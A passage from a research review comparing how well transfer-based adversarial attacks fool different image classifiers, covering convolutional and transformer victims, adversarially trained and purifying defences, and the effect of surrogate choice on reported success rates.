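| L2T | 95.1% | 63.2% | 93.3% | 79.6% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

Leaving out transformers inflates the average success rates of weak and middling attacks much more than those of the strongest ones. Adding the four transformer-type models to the three convolutional ones lowers the momentum attack's average from 49.6% to 34.3%, but lowers that of OPS only from 98.7% to 96.5%. The average for DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically before each gradient calculation, drops from 96.9% to 81.8%.

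The effect can vary widely among the middling attacks. The patch-wise attack spreads to neighbouring pixels any change that would exceed the limit, while variance tuning corrects each gradient with gradients from nearby images. The two attacks are one point apart on the convolutional victims but 27 points apart on the transformer-type victims. Adding more convolutional networks like these three, however many, would probably not reveal the larger gap.

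OPS computes its gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image, but its surrogate is still a single ResNet-50. An attacker evidently doesn't need a transformer surrogate to fool a transformer, at least at this limit. This result undercuts the idea that the two designs have separate weaknesses.

But a gap between victims is hard to see when success rates are near 100%. OPS fails on 1.2% of images against VGG-16 and on 9.4% against ViT, nearly eight times as many, so the transformer is still harder to fool. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also raises the objection that a perturbation as large as 16/255 may simply ruin the image. Running OPS at 4/255 or 8/255 would show whether the gap has closed or is only hidden by the high success rates.

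### Why are transformers harder to fool?

The most common explanation is that the two designs process images differently. A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network covers only a few neighbouring pixels, whereas a transformer's attention can combine information from the whole image in the first block. A perturbation computed on a convolutional network may therefore consist mainly of fine local patterns that have little effect on a transformer. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) offers this as a possible reason why, in its tests, examples made for ViTs fooled convolutional networks more often than examples made for convolutional networks fooled ViTs.

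*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) makes a similar argument, that ViTs rely less than convolutional networks on high-frequency patterns, which change rapidly from pixel to pixel. To fool a ViT, an attack therefore has to disturb coarser features, which convolutional networks use too. This would explain both the asymmetry and the gap. It is still an interpretation, since the models compared differ in size and training as well as design.

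In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that different models base their labels on different parts of the object. In one of their heatmaps, ResNet-18's label for a snake depends mostly on its belly, and Swin's on its head and tail. But a few heatmaps can't establish the cause of a transfer gap, and the paper's baseline results don't divide neatly between convolutional networks and transformers. With ResNet-18 as surrogate, random resizing and padding fools DenseNet-121 90.4% of the time, ResNet-101 61.7% and Visformer 53.4%. The gap between the two convolutional victims is 28.7 points, while the gap between ResNet-101 and Visformer is 8.3.

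#### Attention and patches

Some experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) leaves the surrogate unchanged but ignores the part of the gradient that passes through its attention units. When Yu and colleagues combined this change with input diversity on ViT-B/16, the success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 36.7% to 51.1%. Attention gradients therefore make attacks from a ViT surrogate transfer less well. The 2021 paper concludes that the features of transformers and convolutional networks are more similar than one might suspect.

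Yu and colleagues also reran the method that attacks every block's class token. It raised success on ResNet-50 to 47.4%, but it lowered success on Swin-B and ViT-L for all five attacks they combined it with. They write in their caption that both methods help against every victim, but their results contradict this. Neither method changes the victim, so neither can explain why a transformer is hard to fool with attacks crafted on a convolutional surrogate.

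Patch size has a clearer effect, but only between transformers. A ViT with 16-pixel patches divides a 224-pixel image into a grid of 196 squares and applies the same weights to each, while one with 32-pixel patches divides it into 49. A perturbation that exploits one grid may therefore not work on the other. Yu and colleagues found that examples transfer extremely well between transformers with the same patch size, and that patch size matters more than model size. When the victims were convolutional networks, the surrogate's patch size made no consistent difference.

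Image size has much the same effect. In Mahmood and colleagues' study, adversarial examples from ViT-B/16 fooled the 224-pixel version of ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time, but the 512-pixel version only 39.6%. Examples from ResNet-50 fooled the 512-pixel version slightly more often than the 224-pixel one (24.7% against 18.8%). Patch layout thus helps explain which transformers resemble one another, but does little to explain why they resist attacks from a ResNet.

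#### Size and training

Larger transformers are harder to fool. With input diversity on ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues' success rate falls from 18.9% to 9.8% to 7.1% across the three sizes of DeiT, and from 12.1% to 7.1% to 2.9% across the three sizes of ViT. These comparisons keep the basic design fixed, whereas the usual contrast between convolution and attention also varies the age of the models. All the convolutional victims in Yu and colleagues' panel and in Wang and colleagues' are designs from 2018 or earlier, so some of the apparent difference between convolution and attention may be a difference between older and newer models.

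Mahmood and colleagues' results on BiT models support this suspicion. Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled the larger BiT model 24.4% of the time, almost the same rate as for ViT-B/16, although BiT is a convolutional network. In the opposite direction, examples from the smaller BiT model, which is also a 50-layer ResNet but was trained differently, fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time, while those from ViT-B/16 fooled it 44.0% of the time. The BiT models also differ from ordinary ResNets in some details of design, so training may not be the only reason.

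The best evidence on training comes from Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They used transfer as a measure of how alike two classifiers are. For models *A* and *B*, they computed adversarial examples on each, tried them on the other and averaged the two rates:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B) = \log\left[100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{A\to B} + r_{B\to A}\right)\right]$$

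Here *r* is the share of adversarial examples that fool the other model, counting only images that both models label correctly. Hwang and colleagues applied this score to 69 ImageNet models, using a 50-step attack, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 5,000 images. To keep the comparison fair, they chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83% and excluded those trained on extra data. The score combines both directions of transfer, so it can't show the asymmetry between them.

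Of the 13 design features they examined, the basic type of architecture did most to predict the score. The design of the input layer also mattered, about as much as the presence of attention. They then held the architecture fixed and varied the training. Converted back from logarithms, their average scores are roughly as follows:

| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
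| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Training settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over all 69 models) | 15% | 15% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training, and the last two rows support this. But the figure for two ResNet-50s falls from 69% to 26% when only the training method changes, which is most of the way to the 15% for models with different architectures. The 69 models also differ somewhat in their training, so the 15% does not reflect architecture alone. Some of the training methods in the third row differ more than those of a typical pair of victims, so that row indicates how large the effect of training can be, rather than how large it usually is.

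*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compared convolutional networks and transformers under equal training. Earlier studies had found transformers much more robust, but convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe resisted adversarial attacks about equally well. That result concerns robustness in general and doesn't show that equal training would also close the gap in how well attacks transfer to the two kinds of model.

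*Defense That Attacks* compared ordinary and adversarial training for the same four surrogate architectures, three convolutional networks and a small ViT. Adversarial training of the surrogate lowered the average accuracy of ordinarily trained victims from 32.9% to 26.6%. It also made attacks more effective when the surrogate was convolutional and the victim a transformer, or the reverse. The study can't isolate the effect of architecture, because the ViTs were also trained differently. The paper describes its adversarial training as identical for all models, but according to its appendix, the ViTs used a different optimiser and training schedule because the convolutional networks' settings reduced the ViTs' accuracy.

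Based on these experiments, differences in size and training probably cause a good part of the gap, alongside architecture. A simple experiment is still missing, in which a ResNet and a ViT of similar size are trained with the same recipe and then both attacked from a third model.

### Transformers are several kinds of victim

In Wang and colleagues' panel, plain ViT is nearly always the hardest of the four transformer-type models to fool. The other three have more in common with convolutional networks. PiT and Swin shrink their grids of patches in stages, as a ResNet shrinks its feature maps, and Visformer combines convolution with attention. The momentum attack succeeds on 14.5% of images against ViT, 22.5% against PiT, 26.2% against Visformer and 28.1% against Swin. Its lowest success rate against a convolutional victim is 37.4%, on Inception-v3.

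For some attacks, success rates on convolutional and transformer victims overlap. P2FA, which disturbs the most important features in a middle layer and then works back to the pixels, succeeds 84.0% of the time on Inception-v3 and 86.0% on Visformer, but only 43.7% on ViT. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the momentum attack from ResNet-50, which succeeds 39.0% of the time on Inception-v3, 38.0% on PVT-v2 (another transformer that works in stages), 35.7% on MobileViT (a hybrid with convolution), and 9.4% on ViT-B.

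Even a specific model name may not identify a transformer victim well. The 2025 paper reports 33.0% on Swin-B for the momentum attack, while Yu and colleagues report 5.5% for the same attack and surrogate on a victim of the same name. The two papers' figures for ViT-B are much closer, at 9.4% and 6.2%. Differences in set-up would presumably affect both victims, so the papers may have used Swin weights from different training runs.

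Hwang and colleagues also grouped the 69 models by how well attacks transfer between them, and the clusters did not follow the usual division between convolutional networks and transformers. Swin-T was in the same cluster as ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network whose input layer also cuts the image into 4-pixel patches. Visformer was grouped with PiT, and ViT-S/16 with DeiT and two designs that use neither convolution nor attention. ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, was in a separate cluster with several convolutional networks. Adding only Swin or Visformer to a convolutional panel would make it mixed but could still leave out the victims on which most attacks do worst.

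State-space models, a more recent addition, replace attention with a scan that moves through the patches in order and keeps a running summary. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) attacked one such model, VMamba, with examples from several transformers. Those from Swin lowered VMamba's accuracy the most, to between 73.9% and 76.1% depending on its size. The paper attributes this to the staged structure shared by Swin and VMamba, which fits the pattern among the transformers.

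Some panels now include victims of this kind. *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) used only plain ViTs as its transformers and lists DeiT, Swin, hybrids and Mamba-based models as future work. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reports attack success separately for convolutional networks, transformers, state-space models and robust models. Its attack queries a model while building each image, but the paper then tests the finished images on all four groups, as a transfer study would.

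## Are the defended models of 2017–2018 still a fair test of robust victims?

The defended models of 2017–2018 are no longer a good guide to how an attack would do against a robust victim. Recent attacks often fool them. Most attacks still fail on networks with stronger adversarial training if the attacker computes the adversarial images on an ordinary surrogate. A robust surrogate makes those networks much easier to fool, so a modern robust victim is a hard test mainly for attackers who use an ordinary one.

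### How modern adversarial training differs

The three defended networks in the usual panel learned partly from single-step examples computed on other networks. In modern adversarial training, the engineer computes them on the network in training, usually in several steps, and looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the most damaging change within the limit ε. *Defense That Attacks* gives the objective as

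$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the change to the picture. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM run on the network itself. Several steps also make it harder for the network to do well merely by curving its loss sharply, the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues found in earlier adversarial training.

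Every extra step makes training slower, and researchers have found shortcuts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) uses each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the picture, and repeats each batch several times. With a limit of 4/255, this produced a ResNet-50 that correctly labels 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 31.8% after a 100-step attack with full access. An undefended network keeps roughly 0.05% accuracy under a 50-step attack at half that limit. *Fast is better than free* goes back to a single step but starts it from a random point. It trained an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours, with about the same robustness as the earlier shortcut.

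RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that need no tuning. For ImageNet, the attacks can change each pixel value by at most 4/255. The ensemble-trained Inception networks would presumably score badly, since Tramèr and colleagues found that iterative attacks computed directly on them still succeeded.

That alone doesn't make them unfair victims for a transfer attack, because resisting only transferred images is still a useful defence. But newer transfer attacks fool them too, and by 2025 one succeeded against IncRes-v2ens with 50.9% of its images.

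### Ordinary surrogates against RobustBench models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that researchers test attacks on unseen models mostly against weak defences or none, and with overly large perturbation limits. They first compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020, using nine transfer attacks, four query attacks and 5,000 ImageNet images. Most of the transfer attacks used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers, as the surrogate.

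Like Zheng and colleagues, they count an attack as successful whenever it changes the victim's label. The table gives their results for five of the transfer attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50, 4/255 | Robust ResNet-50, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50, 16/255 | Robust ResNet-50, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Input diversity | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
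| Translation-invariant (smooths the gradient) | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
| Admix (mixes in other images) | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |

LGV briefly retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves many versions of it during the retraining and attacks them together. It is the strongest of the five on the ordinary network, but at 4/255 it almost never works on the robust one. The paper's introduction reports a drop from 87.39% on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 2.17% on a robust ResNet-18, and the drop is just as steep when both are ResNet-50s. At 16/255, running the momentum attack for five times as many steps raised its success rate on the robust network only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

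The ranking of the attacks changes too. The translation-invariant attack is the weakest of the five on the ordinary network and the strongest on the robust one at 16/255, though its lead over LGV is tiny. Query attacks can do better than any of these. Square Attack, which modifies random squares of the image and keeps the modifications that help, changed about 16% of the robust network's labels at 4/255.

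Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine RobustBench models with the same kind of surrogate, six of which are in the table. The first two, from 2020, use plain adversarial training, while the others add methods such as large-scale pretraining, heavy data augmentation or a changed input layer.

| Victim | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Momentum success, 4/255 | Momentum success, 16/255 | LGV success, 16/255 |
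|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (2020) | 25.3% | 1.3% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 38.1% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| ViT-S with a convolutional input layer | 48.1% | 0.9% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Mixture of ConvNeXt-V2-L and Swin-L | 58.5% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Swin-L | 59.6% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 4.8% |

At 4/255, attacks succeed so rarely that these victims are hardly useful for comparing them. At 16/255, the momentum attack succeeds on Swin-L a little over a quarter as often as on the 2020 ResNet-18. Leaderboard accuracy is a fair but imperfect guide to resistance against transferred images. WideResNet-50-2 is far more accurate than ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, yet the momentum attack succeeds equally rarely on both at 4/255.

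The mixture combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranks second on the leaderboard, but at a limit of 4/255 the momentum attack works on it more often than on the 2020 models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks from ordinary surrogates exploit the ordinary network inside it. They write that the same trends hold at larger limits, but in their results at 16/255 the mixture resists the momentum attack clearly better than the 2020 models do.

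None of the nine victims is an ensemble-trained Inception network, so this study has no direct comparison with the old panel. The two generations look about equally hard to fool with an older attack. Input diversity with momentum succeeded on 13.7% of images against IncRes-v2ens in Wan and colleagues' rerun, and on 12.1% against the robust ResNet-50 here. Against stronger attacks, the newer generation seems more robust. With ten steps and an ordinary surrogate, no transfer attack in this study changed more than 18% of the robust ResNet-50's labels at 16/255, far below the 50.9% reached on IncRes-v2ens. The two figures come from different attacks, images and surrogates, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

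### The surrogate decides how hard a robust victim is

Djilani and colleagues also replaced their ordinary surrogate with a robust network of the same architecture, WideResNet-101-2, and kept the limit at 4/255. The momentum attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.9% on Swin-L, from 0.6% to 9.7% on ConvNeXt-L and from 1.0% to 12.4% on the robust ResNet-18. It fell from 51.6% to 16.0% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

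Their explanation is that an attack on an ordinary surrogate exploits weaknesses that adversarial training has removed from robust victims, whereas an attack on a robust surrogate has to find weaknesses that remain. They measured the gradients of surrogates and victims on 1,000 images and found that a robust victim's gradients align more closely with a robust surrogate's, even when the architectures are very different.

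*Defense That Attacks* found a much larger effect at 16/255. It used four small surrogates and eight larger victims, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack combines momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over versions of the picture from nearly black to full brightness. The clean accuracies and the shares in the last column are calculated from the paper's results for individual victims.

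| Surrogates and victims | Victims' accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates, ordinary victims | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust surrogates, ordinary victims | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary surrogates, robust victims | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust surrogates, robust victims | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The robust victims look much safer than the ordinary ones when the surrogates are ordinary, but they lose a larger share of their accuracy than the ordinary victims do when the surrogates are robust. A paper that tests a robust victim only from an ordinary surrogate therefore measures the mismatch between surrogate and victim as well as the strength of the defence.

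Architecture still matters among robust models. When both the surrogate and the victim are robust convolutional networks, accuracy falls to 9.02%. It falls only to 19.3% when robust convolutional networks attack the robust ViT-B, and to 23.8% when the robust ViT-Tiny attacks robust convolutional networks. (For robust transformers attacking one another, the text reports 11.95%, but the only such pair in the full results has 6.90%.)

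*Defense That Attacks* suggests that robust networks share features of the object. Its heatmaps for a picture of an ostrich show the robust DenseNet relying on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one relying on feather texture and patches of background. Perturbations that disturb features of the object would plausibly affect many networks, but a few heatmaps are weak evidence for this.

The victims in this study are also rather weak by current standards. They were trained with a perturbation limit of only 2/255 and attacked at eight times that limit. The study's ResNet-50 keeps 13.2% accuracy under a direct 20-step attack at 4/255, whereas the 2020 ResNet-50 that Djilani and colleagues used keeps 35.0% under AutoAttack. The study is good evidence that the surrogate's training matters, but it doesn't show that attackers can fool today's best robust models nearly as often.

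#### Does a robust surrogate also help against ordinary victims?

The evidence on robust surrogates conflicts. They did somewhat better than ordinary ones in *Defense That Attacks* and much worse in Djilani and colleagues' tests. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) supports the first result. Its momentum attack from a robust ResNet-50 fooled four ordinary ImageNet victims 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% from an ordinary ResNet-50.

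The perturbation limit may explain the disagreement, because the two studies that favour robust surrogates used 16/255 and the other used 4/255. Changing the features that a robust network relies on probably takes larger changes to the pixels. The surrogates were also trained to different degrees of robustness, so the limit may not be the whole reason. Testing the same surrogates at both limits could separate the two causes.

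#### Input diversity can weaken a robust surrogate

Jiang and Chen's main finding is that the effect of input diversity, the random resizing and padding that many later attacks include by default, depends on the surrogate. They kept the attack and victims fixed and changed only the surrogate. Adding input diversity raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6% with the ordinary surrogate, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with the robust one. The robust surrogate's success fell on all four victims, by about 5 points on Inception-v3 and 16 on ConvNeXt-B.

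Jiang and Chen offer a possible explanation. The gradient of a resized picture points in a slightly wrong direction for the original, but using random versions of the picture averages out noise in the gradient. An ordinary network's gradient is noisy, so the averaging helps more than the error in direction hurts, while a robust network's gradient has little noise to remove. The effect is not universal. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, the change was within 1.5 points of zero and did not reliably go in the expected direction.

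All four of Jiang and Chen's ImageNet victims are ordinary networks, but Djilani and colleagues' results give a rough check on robust ones. With their robust surrogate, input diversity changed success on Swin-L from 8.9% to 8.7% and on the robust ResNet-18 from 12.4% to 13.8%. These changes show no consistent loss, but also nothing close to the 14.3 points that input diversity added in the same study with an ordinary surrogate and an ordinary victim. Djilani and colleagues used a smaller perturbation limit than Jiang and Chen and applied the resizing only half of the time, and both choices could make any harm smaller.

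Evaluators who replace an ordinary surrogate with a robust one, to test a robust victim more fairly, may weaken the attack if they leave the default input diversity on. The victim would then look safer than it is.

### Reading the adversarially trained column

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs a much wider range of attacks on an adversarially trained victim from *Fast is better than free*. DRA has the highest success rate against this victim, 70.8% at a perturbation limit of 16/255. It fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better follow the distribution of real images in each class.

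Success rates on this victim include its ordinary errors, and the benchmark doesn't report the victim's clean error on its 1,000 images. The lowest success rate in the column is an upper limit on that error, provided the attack never turns a wrong label into the right one. That rate is 38.4%, from ADA, an attack that trains a generator and fools VGG-16 89.4% of the time.

With a clean error *c* and a published success rate *S*, the share of correctly labelled pictures that the attack spoils is then

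$$\frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

The last column below uses 38.4% for *c*.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained victim, as published | Adversarially trained victim, without ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 39.7% | 2% |
| Momentum I-FGSM | 57.9% | 40.6% | 4% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 50.5% | 20% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 70.8% | 53% |

By this estimate, ordinary errors account for about 38 of I-FGSM's 39.7 points. If the true clean error is lower, all the corrected figures rise, but I-FGSM would still be far behind the strongest attacks. The correction also makes the differences between attacks clearer. DeCoWA and DRA are within two points of each other on VGG-16, but DRA causes the robust victim to misclassify more than twice as many of the images it had classified correctly.

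DRA's result fits the other evidence that changing the surrogate helps against robust victims. But OPS reaches an estimated 37% with an ordinary ResNet-50, so an attack can fool a robust victim without a robust surrogate, at least at this large limit.

Targeted attacks avoid the problem of ordinary errors, because a victim rarely produces the attacker's chosen label by accident. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, every attack except OPS succeeds 0.3% of the time or less on the adversarially trained victim. L2T, for example, has a success rate of 80.5% on VGG-16 and 0.2% on the adversarially trained victim. OPS has a success rate of 19.7% on VGG-16 and 45.2% on the adversarially trained victim. It would be odd for a defence to make a network more than twice as easy to fool, so the OPS test needs to be rerun before anyone relies on this result.

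### Victims that clean the image first

Adversarial training makes the classifier's weights robust. Other defences put a cleaning step in front of a classifier that may have had no special training. Wang and colleagues include three such defences. HGD, published in 2018, uses a network that learns to remove adversarial noise. NRP also uses a purifying network but trains it differently. DiffPure adds random noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that works by removing noise.

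To fool such a victim, a perturbation has to survive the cleaning and then fool the classifier that follows. Some attacks do both, even though they have almost no effect on an adversarially trained network. The table compares two cleaning defences with an ordinary Inception-v3 and the adversarially trained victim. The last column includes the victim's errors on unperturbed images.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | HGD | DiffPure | Adversarially trained victim |
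|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Momentum I-FGSM | 37.4% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 40.6% |
| Patch-wise (PI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 57.3% | 47.5% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| DeCoWA | 94.2% | 90.1% | 41.3% | 50.5% |
| LTP (a trained generator) | 98.8% | 97.3% | 26.0% | 41.1% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 60.9% |

HGD is the only one of the benchmark's five defences that dates from 2017–2018, and it gives the most direct evidence of how well that generation still works. Against the momentum attack, its error is less than half that of the undefended Inception-v3. Against DeCoWA, LTP and OPS, it does hardly better than no defence. A high score on HGD may therefore show little more than that a new attack works on ordinary networks. LTP scores 97% on HGD, but on the adversarially trained victim it scores only 2.7 points more than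 the weakest attack in the benchmark.

The cleaning defences also differ. The patch-wise attack does worse than variance tuning on HGD but much better on DiffPure. Its coarse patterns probably survive added noise better than fine ones. An attack computed on four convolutional networks at once scores 93.8% on NRP and 20.6% on DiffPure.

Success against one defence can still predict which attacks do better against another, if the attacks are of a similar kind. For the benchmark's 19 attacks that transform the input image, the rank correlation between success rates on HGD and on the adversarially trained victim is 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. For the seven attacks that train a generator or use a generative model, it is 0.04, although their scores on the adversarially trained victim are so close that small changes could reorder them. The success rates themselves differ even where the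 order is similar. BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, scores 84.7% on HGD and 44.8% on the adversarially trained victim, and ordinary errors probably account for about 38 points of that 44.8%.

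## How much do victims related to the surrogate inflate success?

Victims related to the surrogate are usually easier to fool than unrelated ones, and most victims in the commonly used set are related to it. No single correction factor can remove the effect, because its size varies with the attack and the number of surrogates, and because two models with the same architecture can be almost unrelated if they were trained differently.

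### Counting relatives in the customary panel

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, six possible victims remain in the panel. Five are Inception networks, and two of these, Inc-v3ens3 and Inc-v3ens4, have the same architecture as the surrogate. The other victim, ResNet-v2-101, contributes only a sixth of the average success rate, so an attack that fooled every Inception victim 60% of the time and never fooled the ResNet would still average 50%.

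The usual table, with four surrogates and seven victims, contains 24 transfer results. Fifteen are from one Inception network to another, three from an Inception network to the ResNet, and six from the ResNet to an Inception network.

Similarity to the surrogate raises the panel's average success rate, but three of the Inception victims also have a defence, which lowers it, so the average isn't necessarily too high. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack, crafted on Inception-v3, succeeded about three times as often on Inception-v4 as on the defended Inc-v3ens3, even though Inc-v3ens3 is closer to the surrogate in design. The two effects can't be separated with this panel, because its only victim from outside the Inception family is undefended.

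### Every pairing of 48 models

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) made a much broader comparison in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* They took 48 ImageNet models, about three from each of roughly 15 architectures, and tested every model as surrogate against every other as victim. All 48 models label the 100 test images correctly.

They did not measure success at a fixed perturbation limit. Instead, they took the direction of the perturbation from the surrogate and scaled it up or down until it was just large enough to fool the victim. The size needed is the distortion *d*, roughly the average change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. They then compared it with two other distortions for the same victim: that of the best direct attack, which has full access to the victim, and that of the best query attack, which sees only the victim's labels. For surrogate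 *s* and victim *v*, with bars for averages over the images, the score is

$$T_{s,v} = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{s,v}}{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{direct}}}$$

A score of 1 means the transferred perturbation is as efficient as a direct attack, and 0 means it is no better than a query attack. The score is negative if the transferred perturbation has to be larger than the one found by queries.

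When Maho and colleagues arranged the 48 models by architecture, blocks of high scores appeared where surrogate and victim belonged to the same group. Scores for the MobileNetV2 and ReXNet architectures, for example, were close to 0.7. But EfficientNet-B0 was a better surrogate for the large MixNet than the medium MixNet was, and ConViT examples transferred exceptionally well to Twins, although the two designs are very different. Some models were good or bad surrogates for almost any victim.

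For the rest of the study, they did not let the attacker use a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. The table gives the resulting scores for three transfer attacks. TAIG combines input transformations with integrated gradients, and DWP computes its gradients on pruned versions of the surrogate.

| Choice of surrogate | Input diversity | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
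| One whose labels agree most with the victim's | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| One whose examples fool the attacker's other models most easily | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| One chosen by both criteria | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| The best one | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Three at random | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| The best three | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

With a single random surrogate, all three attacks did worse on average than the query attack. Even the best unrelated surrogate scored 0.52, compared with about 0.7 in the strongest family blocks.

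A negative score means that the transfer attack needed a larger perturbation than the query attack, not that it needed more queries. The query attacker sent the victim 2,000 images with each of three methods, and the study kept the smallest perturbation, whereas the transfer attacker needs only the few queries it takes to find the right scale. The score also depends on averages, which a few images can dominate. Suppose that the direct attack needs a distortion of 0.2 and the query attack 10, while the transfer attack needs 5 on 90 of 100 images and 80 on the other ten. Its average is 12.5 and its score −0.26, although it beats the query attack on 90% of the images. Distortions that large do occur. In one of the study's examples, a picture of a mouse, the best surrogate needed 5.62, a random one 35.9 and the worst 87.8. An ordinary test would record the last two as failures, because a perturbation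 within the customary limit of 16/255 can never exceed 16 on this scale.

These results also show why the mix of victims matters. A typical model in the study has two relatives among the 47 others. If those two scored 0.7 and the other 45 scored −0.16, the average would be −0.12, so the relatives would hardly affect it. If five of six victims were relatives, the same two scores would average 0.56. This is only an illustration, because 0.7 comes from the strongest blocks and none of the 48 models is an Inception network.

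### Attacks that use several surrogates

An attacker with several surrogates has more chances to include a relative of the victim. Many such attacks also query the victim. They compute an adversarial example on a weighted mixture of the surrogates, try it on the victim, and use the response to adjust the weights for the next attempt. *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reported success of these methods comes from adjusting the weights or from a favourable choice of surrogates.

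*TransferBench* has three basic scenarios. In the homogeneous scenario, the surrogates resemble the victim, and in the heterogeneous scenario, they come from other families. The robust scenario keeps the homogeneous set-up but uses robust victims. Including variations, the abstract lists 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the project's website lists 16.

The homogeneous surrogates gave high success rates, and surrogates from other families gave sharply lower ones. Adjusting the weights did not help. A baseline that weights all the surrogates equally, and queries the victim only to check whether an image has worked, did better than the methods that learn from the queries. Brau and colleagues therefore conclude that most of the gains come from surrogate similarity rather than the design of the algorithm. In their poster, they report that the published methods fall below the baseline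 when the surrogates are diverse or mismatched, while in their slides they extend this to every scenario.

The earlier methods had also used different numbers of surrogates. Most of the eight methods in the slides used three or four, but one used 10 and another 20. A reader comparing papers could therefore attribute to the algorithm an advantage that came from using more surrogates.

The conclusion is convincing for the methods that *TransferBench* tested, because it compares different algorithms with the same surrogates and the same algorithm with different surrogates. It doesn't extend to all transfer attacks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, OPS fooled ViT about twelve times as often as the basic attack did when both used the same ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li et al., 2025) reports a gain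 of 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier method for an attack that varies a single surrogate's weights and internal features as it runs. The victims included both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Algorithms can therefore produce large gains, including on unrelated victims, but a paper has to hold the surrogates fixed to show it.

A pool of similar surrogates can also improve transfer to victims from other families. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) trained a generator to alter any photograph so that the surrogate classifies it as a chosen class, such as "fire truck". Replacing one ResNet-50 surrogate with four ResNets of different sizes raised the rate at which victims gave the chosen label from 78.15% to 90.43% on VGG-19 and from 81.64% to 94.39% on DenseNet-121. All of these are convolutional networks, so the result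 is weak evidence about transformers.

### What makes two models related?

Researchers define model families very differently. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) calls an attack homogeneous if it uses a set of convolutional networks to attack any convolutional victim, and reports that success drops significantly when the victims are transformers. By this definition, all six victims in the usual panel, including the ResNet, are related to Inception-v3. Maho and colleagues use much narrower families and list ResNet and ResNetV2 as separate architectures, so their rule presumably still allows a ResNetV2 surrogate against a ResNet. Some of the surrogates they treat as unrelated to the victim are therefore close relatives of it by most other standards, and a stricter rule might further lower the scores in their table.

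#### Architecture

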